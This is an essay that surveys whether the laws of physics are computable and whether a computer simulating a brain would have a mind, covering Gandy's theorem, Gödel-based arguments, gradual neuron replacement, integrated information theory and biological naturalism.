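Deutsch's original 1985 principle was stricter in that it required a universal computer, working by finite means, to simulate every finite physical system perfectly. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) explains that "perfectly" means the computer's outputs have exactly the same probabilities as the system's. Deutsch noted that a Turing machine can't meet this standard for classical physics, because it moves through separate states while classical quantities vary continuously, so he proposed a universal quantum computer instead. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster, but they can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, so the difference between the two machines doesn't matter if approximation is good enough.

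In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson bases his belief in the physical thesis on what physicists have learned about quantum gravity. Calculations about black holes suggest that a region of finite size can hold only a finite amount of information. The part of the universe from which people can receive signals would then hold a finite amount, about 10^122 quantum bits according to an estimate discussed in the comments on Aaronson's *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*. This is a good reason to expect computable laws, but nobody has directly tested the theoretical work behind it.

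### Gandy's theorem

Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, proved in 1980 that a large class of machines can't compute more than a Turing machine. The proof applies to machines whose parts can't be smaller than some minimum size and whose signals can't exceed some maximum speed, such as that of light. Gandy turned these physical assumptions into four principles:

1. A rule takes the machine from each state to the next.
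2. There is a limit to how many levels of parts within parts a state can have.
3. The machine consists of a limited number of types of basic part.
4. What happens to each part in one step depends only on its immediate neighbourhood.

Conway's Game of Life satisfies all four. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three neighbours are on. The grid can be any size, and any number of cells can change at once, but a computer can always work out the next state by checking each cell's neighbours.

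Gandy's argument depends mostly on the fourth principle. If signals have a maximum speed and parts have a minimum size, only a limited number of parts can affect any given part in one step. Gandy excluded analogue machines, which use continuously varying quantities, and machines that depend on signals with no maximum speed.

Copeland and colleagues argue that a machine could satisfy Gandy's physical assumptions and still solve the halting problem. Einstein's theory of gravity allows spacetimes in which a computer runs forever while an observer elsewhere ages by an hour. To find out whether a program ever stops, the observer writes down 0, for "runs forever", and has the computer run the program. If the program stops, the computer sends a signal and the observer changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour, the number on the paper is correct. Gandy's proof doesn't cover this machine because, if the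 program never stops, the computer has no last step from which the final answer could follow.

Some physicists think such a machine might work near a huge rotating black hole. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a machine that needs unlimited matter and runs forever is certain to break down eventually. Nothing in a brain resembles this arrangement.

Gandy's theorem doesn't show that brains are computable. In current physics, voltages and fields vary continuously, and quantum events involve chance, so a brain isn't the kind of machine he described. His result would apply if space, time and matter turned out to be discrete at a very small scale and to follow deterministic rules.

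### A wave with an uncomputable future

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an uncomputable solution to the three-dimensional wave equation, a familiar equation in physics. They described a starting shape that a computer can calculate to any precision, and proved that no computer can do the same for the resulting wave.

The reason is that waves can come to a focus. Suppose the starting displacement depends only on the distance r from a central point, so that we can write it as f(r), and that the medium is at rest. If the waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the displacement at the centre at time t is:

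u(0, t) = f(t) + t f′(t)

Here f′ is the slope of the starting shape. A program that can calculate a shape's height may be unable to calculate its slope, because a ripple too low to notice can still be steep. One that is a millionth of a unit high and a billionth wide has a slope of about a thousand. The starting shape needs ripples on ever smaller scales, arranged so that calculating the slope would require solving an uncomputable problem. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that if a computer can calculate both the starting height and the starting slope, it can also calculate the wave.

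Copeland and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a starting shape could exist physically. It couldn't exist in sound waves, since air has no ripples finer than the gaps between its molecules. It is even less likely to matter in a nerve fibre, where the spread of voltage tends to smooth out small ripples.

### Constants with endless digits

Most real numbers are uncomputable, because there are more real numbers than programs. If lengths and voltages can take any real value, nearly all of those values have digits that no program can generate. One such value could encode the solution to the halting problem, with its nth binary digit equal to 1 if program number n stops and 0 if it doesn't.

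If a constant of nature had this value, no single program could compute its effects to every level of precision. But nobody could use the constant to solve the halting problem without measuring it, and each further binary digit requires twice the precision. Reading the hundredth binary digit of a length of about a metre would require measuring it to within 10^-30 metres, about a million-billionth of the width of a proton.

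This possibility also arises for brains. Hava Siegelmann showed in the 1990s that an idealised neural network could compute any function on strings of digits if its connection strengths were suitable real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a network couldn't work reliably because it would need unlimited precision, and anyone who wanted to build one would first have to know the uncomputable numbers for its connections. Connections between nerve cells also consist of a limited number of jostling molecules, so their strengths don't stay fixed to even twenty decimal places.

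Truly random events raise a similar issue. If radioactive atoms decayed at random forever, the record of their decays would almost certainly be an uncomputable sequence. Aaronson therefore allows the Turing machine access to randomness. The simulation then produces a different sequence with the same statistics, just as a second sample of the same material would.

### The undecidable spectral gap

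In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can always determine whether a material has a spectral gap, meaning a gap between its lowest possible energy and the next energy level. In materials without one, the energies above the lowest form a continuous range. The three researchers designed interactions between atoms on an infinite flat grid so that the existence of a gap depended on whether a certain Turing machine stopped. A program that could always detect a gap could therefore solve the halting problem.

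Their proof still allows a computer to simulate any finite piece of the material. With enough time and memory, a computer could calculate the energy levels of a grid of a thousand atoms, or a billion, as precisely as anyone wanted. But no program can always determine whether a larger grid will behave differently, because the change can occur at a size that no program can predict.

The result therefore counts against the super-bold thesis, but not the bold one. Copeland and colleagues suggest it means that brains might be uncomputable even under current quantum mechanics. That seems too strong, because a brain has a definite, finite size and operates for a finite time. The three researchers who proved the result also called their own model highly artificial.

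### Left-handed particles on a grid

In a lecture, the physicist David Tong argued that the universe isn't a simulation, because the weak force's distinction between left-handed and right-handed particles is hard to preserve on a grid. Aaronson reports in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* that Tong quickly admitted the claim was "clickbait" for a talk about this difficulty.

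Aaronson's main point is that the failure of one method doesn't make a piece of physics uncomputable. At the start of 2024, physicists already had ways around the difficulty, but they hadn't proved that any of them always worked. One method adds an extra dimension to space and puts the left-handed particles on one boundary and their right-handed partners on another, far away.

The constructions Craig and Witten published in 2026 went further, but no one has proved that they have a suitable limit, so the case for step 3 as a claim about the whole universe still has a gap. This gap hardly affects brains, because their chemistry depends on electromagnetism, which treats left and right alike. The weak force makes some potassium atoms in the body decay, but a program can represent those decays as random events with a known rate.

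### Why brains may not need exact computation

A nerve cell's voltage fluctuates because heat jostles its molecules and the channels in its membrane open and close partly at random. Suppose these fluctuations are about a tenth of a millivolt and a computer calculates the voltage to within a millionth of a millivolt. The rounding error is then a hundred thousand times smaller than the fluctuations the cell already has. If a mind depended on voltage differences smaller than that error, ordinary body heat would constantly disrupt it.

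But small errors can grow. If an error doubled every hundredth of a second, it would be about 10^30 times larger after one second. A computer could compensate by starting with a hundred more binary digits for each second of prediction, but nobody could measure a living brain that precisely. The simulation and the brain would soon differ in which cells fired and when.

This may not matter for step 4. Two exact copies of a brain would also diverge if heat jostled them differently, and we would not conclude that one of them had no mind. Aaronson describes a suitable standard for the quantum case, in which a program would generate papers at random with the same probabilities as a person. It wouldn't need to predict the brain's exact future or the exact paper the person will write, though whether it would have a mind is a separate question.

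A defender of the four-step argument can therefore replace step 3 with a weaker claim, that a computer can reproduce what a brain does with errors no larger than the brain's own noise. The known candidates for uncomputable physics give little reason to doubt this claim. To refute it, someone would have to show that brains reliably do something uncomputable despite the noise. John Lucas and Roger Penrose claim to have found an example in human mathematical reasoning.

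### Gödel's theorems and human mathematicians

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Consistency matters because an inconsistent system can prove anything, as *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) notes in its summary of the subject. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about consistent formal systems that include basic arithmetic:

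- **First theorem:** there are statements about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.
- **Second theorem:** the system can't prove its own consistency.

The halting problem helps explain the first theorem. Suppose a system proved only truths and could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. A computer could then run any program while searching through all the system's possible proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or the computer would find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So some programs run forever even though the system can't prove that they do.

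Lucas published an argument from Gödel's work to the conclusion that minds aren't machines in 1961, and Penrose developed it in books from 1989 onwards. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a computer program captures everything a human mathematician can establish. Its results form a formal system, F.
2. By Gödel's second theorem, if F is consistent, F can't prove that F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
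4. So the mathematician can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts step 1.
5. The same reasoning applies to every program, so no program captures what human mathematicians can do.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that nothing justifies step 3. Gödel proved that *if* F is consistent, F can't prove that it is. A computer can prove this conditional too. To do more than the computer, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, but F would be enormously complicated, because it would reproduce all of that person's mathematical abilities. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction.

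Aaronson replied similarly when he debated Penrose in 2016. He was very confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the standard axioms of set theory seemed consistent to him too, but he said he didn't know whether set theory remains consistent with a certain very strong extra axiom. He judges by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program from guessing in the same way. Turing had already given a similar answer to the argument, that machines needn't be infallible any more than people are.

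Penrose's more careful conclusion is that mathematicians don't use an algorithm that they could *know* to be sound. They could still be using one that they can't know to be sound, or one that sometimes goes wrong. In 1951, Gödel concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could solve. He believed that the mind did surpass machines, but he didn't think his theorems alone proved it.

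Copeland and colleagues add that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out the physical explanation of consciousness that Penrose wants. Turing imagined machines with an "oracle", a component that solves the halting problem by unspecified means. Such a machine can't solve its own halting problem, so Penrose's reasoning would show that the mind surpasses it too. The same would be true of a machine with any more powerful oracle, so the argument would rule out every physical system that anyone could specify.

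Penrose also proposes that gravity makes quantum states collapse in an uncomputable way, and that this happens in the brain's microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside nerve cells. This hypothesis doesn't depend on the argument from Gödel. Experiments could support it, but Copeland and colleagues know of no evidence for it so far. Aaronson doubts that it would help explain consciousness, since a device that solved the halting problem would seem just as robotic as an ordinary computer.

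If Penrose were right about the brain, step 3 would be false and no ordinary computer could reproduce a human mind. Physicalism could still be true, because the uncomputable process would be physical.

### Whether undecidable questions rule out a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply Gödel's theorems to the universe. They treat a final theory of quantum gravity as a formal system and conclude that some truths expressed in its language can't be proved within it, so a purely algorithmic theory would be incomplete. Since every simulation runs on an algorithm, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation. They would complete the theory by adding an uncomputable set of further truths, which they think exists in nature, and they cite the Lucas–Penrose argument to support the idea that people can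 grasp such truths.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what someone can prove about a system with what a computer can run. The Game of Life shows the difference. Some of its patterns behave like universal Turing machines, so no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a computer can find the state after a million generations by applying the rules a million times, without first determining whether the pattern will settle down.

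A computer can work out what happens at a given step in a finite time, but it may be unable to determine whether something will *ever* happen, because that question covers infinitely many steps. A commenter in the forum discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) objected that the reasoning of Faizal and colleagues would apply equally to the Game of Life, which computers simulate easily. The essay *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* made the same objection.

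The conclusion follows only if the next state of the universe depends on the solution to an uncomputable problem, as it does in the one-digit universe whose digits solve the halting problem. Faizal and colleagues suggest that truths about the exact states of black holes might be unprovable. But Gödel's theorems guarantee only that some statements about whole numbers are unprovable, and give no reason to think that any of those statements describes a black hole.

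They also misstate a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which says that a formal system can't prove, of any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity is above a certain limit. They write instead that the system can't decide any statement whose own complexity is above the limit. But if x is a record of a billion coin flips, the statement "x = x" is extremely complex and has a one-line proof.

Even if physics were uncomputable, the universe could still be a simulation. As Aaronson points out, the simulators might live in a universe whose computers can solve problems that ours cannot, such as the halting problem.

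### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computable universe can, without contradiction, contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. This answers a different worry, that such a universe might be impossible because the simulated computer would be running the same simulation, and so on without end.

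Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, in state n, and everything else, in state w. The laws are a function g that gives both states at any time t from their starting values:

g(t, w₀, n₀) = (w_t, n_t)

He assumes that g is computable, which is the physical Church–Turing thesis for this universe. He also assumes what he calls the reverse thesis, that the universe contains a computer able to run any program.

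The proof relies on a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which implies that a program can use a complete copy of its own text. A program that prints itself is a simple example. Wolpert shows that for any time T there is a program n* which, given w₀, calculates g(T, w₀, n*), the state of the entire universe at time T, including the computer that is running n*.

The endless chain of simulations causes no trouble because the calculation can take longer than the period it covers. Suppose the computer needs an hour to work out the state of the universe one minute after the start. Its output will include a description of the computer one minute into the calculation, with most of the work still to do, so the real computer can finish without the simulated one finishing first.

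The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) presents Wolpert's work as a challenge to the belief that each simulated universe must be computationally weaker than the one that runs it. Aaronson had argued for something close to that belief, reasoning that if our descendants simulate universes, their computers have to fit inside our universe, so the simulated ones should contain fewer bits. They disagree because Wolpert assumes a computer that can keep adding memory without limit. No such computer can exist if the accessible universe holds only a finite amount of information, and Wolpert acknowledges that cosmology might rule one out.

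Wolpert also says he does not assume the physical Church–Turing thesis for our universe. His theorem shows that a universe can be computable and still contain a computer able to run any program. This removes one possible objection to step 3, but it provides no evidence that our universe is computable.

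## Whether simulating a mind produces a mind

Suppose steps 1 to 3 of the argument are true, so that minds are physical and a computer can calculate whatever a brain does. Step 4 is the further claim that a computer running the right program would have a mind. John Searle gave the best-known reason to doubt this in 1980. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet. Even a perfect simulation would produce no rain. If thinking is like rain in this respect, a perfect simulation of a brain would not think.

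### Simulated rain and simulated sums

Mark O'Brien answers that simulating something abstract, such as a calculation, produces it, while simulating something physical does not. Peter Hankins, discussing this view on Conscious Entities, gives the example of a flight to Paris. A simulated flight takes nobody to Paris, but the route the program calculates is a real one that a pilot could fly.

One object can have properties of both kinds. Suppose a phone app simulates a pocket calculator, down to the chip and the battery. When the simulated calculator adds 17 and 25, it really does get 42, but its simulated battery can't power a torch. Step 4 is true only if a mind is more like the addition than the battery in this respect.

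Hankins agrees about the route and thinks consciousness may well be more like information than like material stuff. But he objects that a simulation reproduces only the relevant aspects of a thing, and nobody knows which aspects of a brain are relevant to consciousness. Assuming that a computer can reproduce them begs the question.

O'Brien replied in the comments that he had not assumed this and only wanted to show that consciousness *might* be independent of its material. He was answering people who dismiss simulated minds because a simulated waterfall is not wet. He added that his imagined simulation of a person in a room leaves nothing out, since it represents every electron. But a good enough storm simulation would also represent every electron, and it would not make anything wet. So comparing minds to rain does not refute step 4, and comparing them to sums does not support it.

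Another common answer is that simulated rain does make simulated people wet. Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma similarly note in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that simulated water can make a virtual body float or sink. This explains why a dry computer doesn't show that nothing in the simulation gets wet, but it doesn't settle whether the simulated people feel anything. A critic can say that their pain, like their wetness, is only simulated, and deny that simulated pain hurts.

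### Three ways to match a brain

A simulation can match the original in some respects and not in others. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a tiny machine, which we can picture as a lamp with a button and two memory cells, x and y. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and the lamp is on when x is 1. Once a second, both cells change:

new x = old y

new y = old x if the button is up, or the opposite of old x if it is down

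If both cells start at 0 and someone presses the button for one second, the lamp begins to flash, coming on every other second. Pressing the button again while the lamp is on stops the flashing, but pressing it again while the lamp is off makes the lamp stay on.

An engineer could copy this machine in three ways:

- **Matching inputs and outputs.** A table lists every possible sequence of button presses and says when the lamp should be on. Twenty seconds of operation would take about a million rows, and nothing in the table corresponds to y.
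- **Matching internal steps.** A program on a laptop stores a number for x and a number for y and updates them by the same rules. If someone changes the stored y, the later flashes change just as they would in the original.
- **Matching physical causes.** A second circuit, perhaps made of a different material, has two cells that act directly on each other as the original cells do.

In the laptop, a processor fetches the stored y, follows an instruction and writes the result into the stored x, so y does not act directly on x. This worries Hankins, who suspects that the causal relationships in a brain may be essential to thought, and that computers do not reproduce them, because in a computer "there's always a script involved". O'Brien answered that the electronic state that represents one event is still part of the physical chain that leads to the next, and that the program and the electronics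 are two descriptions of the same chain. He seems right that the laptop contains a real chain of causes. But that chain differs from the one in the lamp, and whether the difference would matter for a mind is an open question.

Three imaginary replacements for a human brain separate the three kinds of matching:

| | Same inputs and outputs | Same internal steps | Same physical causes between neurons |
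|---|---|---|---|
| **Giant lookup table** | yes | no | no |
| **Brain simulation on an ordinary computer** | yes | yes | no |
| **Brain with artificial neurons** | yes | yes | yes |

### A brain made of spreadsheets

The lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who described it in 1981, and philosophers call a person controlled by one a Blockhead. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, gives a version that uses an Excel workbook. In it, surgeons remove someone's brain and connect the body's nerves to a computer by radio. At each moment, the computer looks up the state of the eyes, ears and other senses in the first column of a spreadsheet. The second column specifies what the muscles should do, and the third gives the number of the spreadsheet to open next. A single sheet would always produce the same response to the same input, so the body could never learn,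 but with enough sheets it would behave exactly as it did before the operation.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the senses sent only ten yes-or-no signals a second, there would be 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180, possible sequences in a minute, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But anyone who thinks that the right behaviour is enough for a mind has to accept that the machine would have one, whereas Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

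Pelczar thinks the Blockhead has beliefs and intelligence. He argues that beliefs are whatever directly produces the behaviour we use beliefs to explain, and that the brain's pattern of inputs and outputs does this. Natural selection also favoured brains for what they made bodies do, and their internal wiring mainly as a means to that. He thinks experience requires a separate argument, because explaining behaviour isn't why people assume they have experiences.

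David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the Blockhead is static, because someone wrote down all its responses in advance. Pelczar asks us to imagine that before he was born, a demon wrote down in a notebook every response his brain could ever give. The notebook would obviously not deprive him of a mind. He then supposes that his brain cannot change state by itself, and that the demon consults the notebook and moves it from each state to the next. He thinks he would still have a mind.

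The first version of the story does show that having a list of responses is harmless. The second is less convincing, because the demon has taken over the brain's work of getting from one thought to the next, and it is no longer obvious that the brain is thinking. Most computationalists reply more simply that the procedure matters and the workbook is the wrong program. On their view, step 4 needs at least a simulation of what happens inside the brain.

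### Fading and dancing qualia

The most influential argument that experience would survive a change of material is gradual replacement, a thought experiment in which surgeons swap neurons for chips. David Chalmers developed it into two arguments in a 1995 paper. One, which he called "fading qualia," concerns whether experience would disappear (qualia are the qualities of experience). Suppose the patient, Anna, is looking at a ripe tomato.

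1. Suppose that a brain made entirely of chips would have no experience, even if the chips were organised exactly like Anna's neurons.
2. Surgeons replace her neurons one at a time. Each chip responds to every signal as its neuron would have done, so Anna goes on saying and doing exactly what she would have said and done anyway.
3. She has experience at the start and none at the end, so her experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually.
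4. If it vanishes, a single neuron makes the difference between seeing the tomato and seeing nothing, which is hard to believe.
5. If it fades, there is a stage at which Anna sees only a faint pink but sincerely insists that she sees bright red. She is rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about her own experience.
6. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, and concludes that the supposition in step 1 is false.

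The chips might still produce a different experience, such as blue where Anna used to see red. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to exclude this:

1. Suppose the chip brain sees blue where Anna sees red.
2. Somewhere in the series of operations, there must be two stages that differ noticeably in experience although only a small part of the brain has changed between them.
3. Surgeons build the chip version of that part, place it next to the neurons it copies, and install a switch that puts one or the other in control.
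4. Each time they flip the switch, the tomato changes from red to blue or back again.
5. Since both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, Anna never reports a change or shows any sign of noticing one.
6. Chalmers thinks nobody could fail to notice colours dancing before their eyes, so he concludes that the chips would produce the same experience as the neurons.

Chalmers presents this conclusion as one of his psychophysical laws, which hold in our world but not by logical necessity.

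Block argues that these arguments beg the question. If experience depends on neurons, it would change as the neurons disappeared, and Anna might not notice. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), adds that a person's experience can change without her experiencing the change. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that the argument also has an "audience problem". The people Chalmers wants to convince already doubt that a person made of chips would be conscious, so they have no reason to trust what a half-converted patient says about her experience.

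This seems to weaken the arguments without defeating them. People can miss large changes, such as when one object in a picture changes during a brief flicker, but they usually notice once someone tells them where to look. Anna could not notice the change however carefully she attended to the tomato, and a critic of the arguments has to accept that people can be that wrong about their own minds.

Other critics doubt that the chips could exist. Besides exchanging electrical pulses, neurons release nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. According to a study that Seth cites, some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful molecules, so their signals depend on their metabolism.

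Euan McLean pursues this idea in a LessWrong post, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*. A chip that replaced a neuron would need sensors all over its surface for every kind of chemical messenger, and it would need to make new messengers, presumably by recycling the ones it received. An engineer who kept adding such features might find that only a neuron can do everything a neuron does.

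A defender can reply that the thought experiment concerns what is possible in principle, which is fair if the difficulty is only engineering. But the more of a neuron's chemistry a chip has to copy, the less a successful replacement would show about silicon.

### From artificial neurons to an ordinary computer

Even if Chalmers is right about the chips, his argument is not directly about simulation. After Anna's operations, each chip sits where a neuron used to be and acts directly on its neighbours. Billions of chips work at the same time, connected in the same pattern as the original cells. By contrast, a simulation on an ordinary computer stores numbers that represent the neurons, and far fewer processors work through them in turn.

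In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers extended the series to cover such cases. He imagined tiny demons in place of neurons, with one demon gradually taking over the work of two, then of many. In the end, a single demon runs around the skull, updating a slip of paper for each neuron. Chalmers thinks the slips still affect one another in the right pattern, through the demon, so experience should survive.

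Someone who thinks that direct physical causes matter can accept the original series and reject the extension, because merging the demons removes the direct links that the chips preserved. Chalmers can reply that Anna would keep describing bright colours, so her experience would have to fade without her noticing. But both sides can agree that a good simulation would produce those descriptions whether or not it had experience. The extended argument therefore depends heavily on the reports of a system whose experience is in doubt.

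### How integrated information theory works

Tononi's integrated information theory implies that a brain made of suitable chips would be conscious and that a simulated brain would not. According to the theory, a system's amount of consciousness is Φ (phi), a measure of how much its parts affect one another beyond what they do separately.

Two pairs of memory cells show the basic idea. In the copying pair, each cell takes on the other's value once a second. In the separate pair, each cell keeps its own value. In both, the present state completely determines the next one.

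Now cut the connection between the cells and replace any missing signal with a coin flip. Each cell in the copying pair now has an even chance of being 0 or 1, so the probability of the correct next state drops from 1 to 1/4. Measured in bits, the loss is:

log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2

The separate pair loses nothing, because neither cell took input from the other. In this simplified calculation, the copying pair has 2 bits of integrated information and the separate pair has none. The full theory, as set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), uses a different formula, which covers causes as well as effects and is applied to the cut that makes the least difference.

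If all the cells start at 0, both pairs stay at 0 forever, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. Φ depends on what the parts *could* do to each other as well as what they do. For the same reason, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2015) that a silent neuron can contribute to an experience if it could have fired, but not if a drug has disabled it.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and even pass through the same sequence of overall states, yet have different amounts of integrated information. So under integrated information theory, a computer that matched a brain's internal steps would not necessarily have the same consciousness.

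### Why the theory denies experience to a simulated brain

In an earlier draft of their article, *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the computer. They accept that the simulation might reproduce every relevant interaction between neurons. But they argue that the simulated neurons are virtual, so finding out whether the computer is conscious requires examining its real parts, such as transistors, and how they affect one another.

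According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would then probably break down into many small pieces, whatever software it was running. But the theory doesn't require living cells. A silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human one if its parts affected one another in much the same way.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall, Tononi, Koch and others tested the claim about computers on a small scale. They designed a basic computer from 117 on–off units and had it perfectly simulate another small system. Chandaria and colleagues report that the simulated system had 391.25 units of integrated information, while the computer had less than 6. Findlay and colleagues also showed that this difference does not depend on which system the computer simulates. They conclude that if the theory is right,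 a computer could reproduce everything a person does, possibly by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

This theory is consistent with everything that steps 1 to 3 require:

- It does not change any law of physics. Neurons and transistors behave just as physicists expect.
- Its definitions are mathematical.
- It gives no reason to think that physics is uncomputable. With a complete description of a brain and enough time, a program could calculate the brain's Φ, although the calculation is far too long to carry out in practice.
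- It implies that two systems with exactly the same physical causes have the same experience.

Tononi and Koch call consciousness a fundamental property and sympathise with panpsychism, which many physicalists would reject. But a physicalist can keep the mathematics of integrated information theory and say that experience is nothing more than a certain pattern of physical causes.

So steps 1 to 3 could all be true while step 4 is false. The theory only has to be possible, not true, to show this. The four-step argument therefore needs an extra premise, computationalism, to exclude theories of this kind.

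There are serious reasons to doubt the theory. It implies that a sensor connected to a single memory element has a tiny amount of experience, which Tononi and Koch accept. Scott Aaronson calculated in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a person, although it did nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that too. The main evidence for the theory comes from stimulating people's cortex with a magnetic pulse. The response is widespread and complex when they are conscious, and simpler or more local when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. But computationalists can accept that result, because it doesn't test what the theory implies about computers.

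Other critics dispute the theory's treatment of simulations. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual replacement to argue against the claim that even a flawless simulation of a brain would lack consciousness. Kanai and Ma question treating transistors as the computer's basic units. Groups of many transistors might capture the computer's organisation better, and the theory could give a different result for those groups. They also point out that the theory allows a system to be conscious at only one level of detail, the one with the most integrated information. If a system could be conscious at several levels, a simulated brain might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the theory's result for its transistors.

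### Computationalism as a working hypothesis

Writers on consciousness usually call computationalism "computational functionalism". Many researchers adopt it without claiming to have proved it, as Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors did in a 2023 report on whether AI systems could be conscious. Simon and Long (2023) explain in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* that the group derived a list of indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness and checked whether AI systems had them.

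One of these theories, global workspace theory, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain selects it and makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, it seems possible to build mechanisms like this into conventional computers. The group concluded that there were "no obvious technological barriers" to building AI systems that satisfy the indicators.

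Seth notes that the group openly acknowledged that its conclusions depend on computationalism. Adopting computationalism as a hypothesis is reasonable because it turns an intractable question into several that researchers can investigate by examining how a system works. But finding a global workspace in a computer would not show that computationalism is true. Someone who accepts integrated information theory could agree that the workspace was there and still deny that the computer was conscious.

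Chandaria and colleagues drop the assumption and assign probabilities to different views about what experience depends on. Their model combines these probabilities with evidence about a particular system. In their examples, the probability that a current language model has the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Much of the difference comes from how likely the assessor thinks it is that experience depends on computation. They present these figures to test how sensitive the result is to such assumptions, not as estimates.

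### Anil Seth's biological naturalism

Seth, a neuroscientist, thinks computationalism is probably false. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be based on carbon, and his view doesn't rely on a special life force. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that conscious AI would be more plausible if engineers made machines more like brains or living organisms.

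Seth's main argument is that brains have nothing like the division between software and hardware that engineers build into computers. Programmers can ignore the transistors because the designers made sure that small physical differences do not affect the program. Brains faced no selection pressure to work this way. A neuron's signals depend on the chemicals around it, its changing shape and the metabolism that keeps it alive, and its activity alters all of these in turn. Seth therefore doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is.

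Seth supports this with an idea that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022. An ordinary program is "immortal" because it can run the same way on another machine after the first is gone. This requires each machine to use energy correcting errors, so that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0. Brains use so little energy that they probably do not work this way. If they compute at all, Seth argues, their computations are probably "mortal", meaning inseparable from the particular tissue that carries them out.

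These arguments give good reasons to expect that copying a brain's activity in another material would be very hard. They are less effective against the claim that a successful copy would have a mind. Seth argues that even if someone simulated the neurons along with their chemistry and metabolism, the computer would perform a different computation from the brain's and the match would not be exact. But brains are noisy enough that a mind probably doesn't need an exact match, and Seth still has to explain why simulated metabolism would not be enough.

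Pelczar distinguishes two explanations that a biological naturalist could give for why consciousness depends on biology. Cao's is that only living material can do what consciousness requires, because nothing else has the right combination of abilities. If engineers found another material that could do the same, her argument would give no reason to deny that the resulting system is conscious. Block thinks biology may contribute something to experience besides what it enables the brain to do. He points out that the only systems we are sure are conscious work mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

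It is hard to know how much weight to give Block's observation. The creatures we are sure are conscious are also alive, made of carbon and descended from other living things, and their brains carry out complicated computations. Since these features occur together, looking at more animals won't reveal which feature matters. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Ma and Kanai report that Block himself acknowledges that introspection alone cannot settle whether the "meat" or the computation is crucial.

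Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to say exactly what a living cell contributes. If the contribution is a pattern of causes and effects, another material might reproduce it. If it is a chemical process that nothing else can replace, a simulation will lack it, just as a simulated chloroplast makes no sugar. They prove that a simulation has the same experience as a brain if experience depends only on a system's own causal organisation and the simulation really has the brain's organisation. They admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that calling something a simulation is not, by itself, a reason to deny that it is conscious.

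Their challenge applies to both sides. A biological naturalist has to say what a simulation leaves out, and a defender of step 4 has to give some reason to think it leaves out nothing that matters. Hankins made the same demand of O'Brien, and nobody has yet met it.

### Euan McLean on whether the mind is a program

McLean used to consider computationalism about 80 per cent likely to be true, and by the end of 2024 he had lowered this to about 30 per cent. In his series of posts, which includes *Is the mind a program?* (2024), he separates two claims about simulated brains:

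- **The practical claim:** a simplified simulation that fits on Earth and runs as fast as a real brain would have the same experience as that brain.
- **The theoretical claim:** a perfect simulation of every atom in the brain would have the same experience.

He disputes the practical claim, arguing as Seth does that probably no level of description simpler than the full biology captures everything a mind does. Computers need to keep software separate from hardware so that people can install new programs, but brains never install new programs and would waste energy by keeping the two apart.

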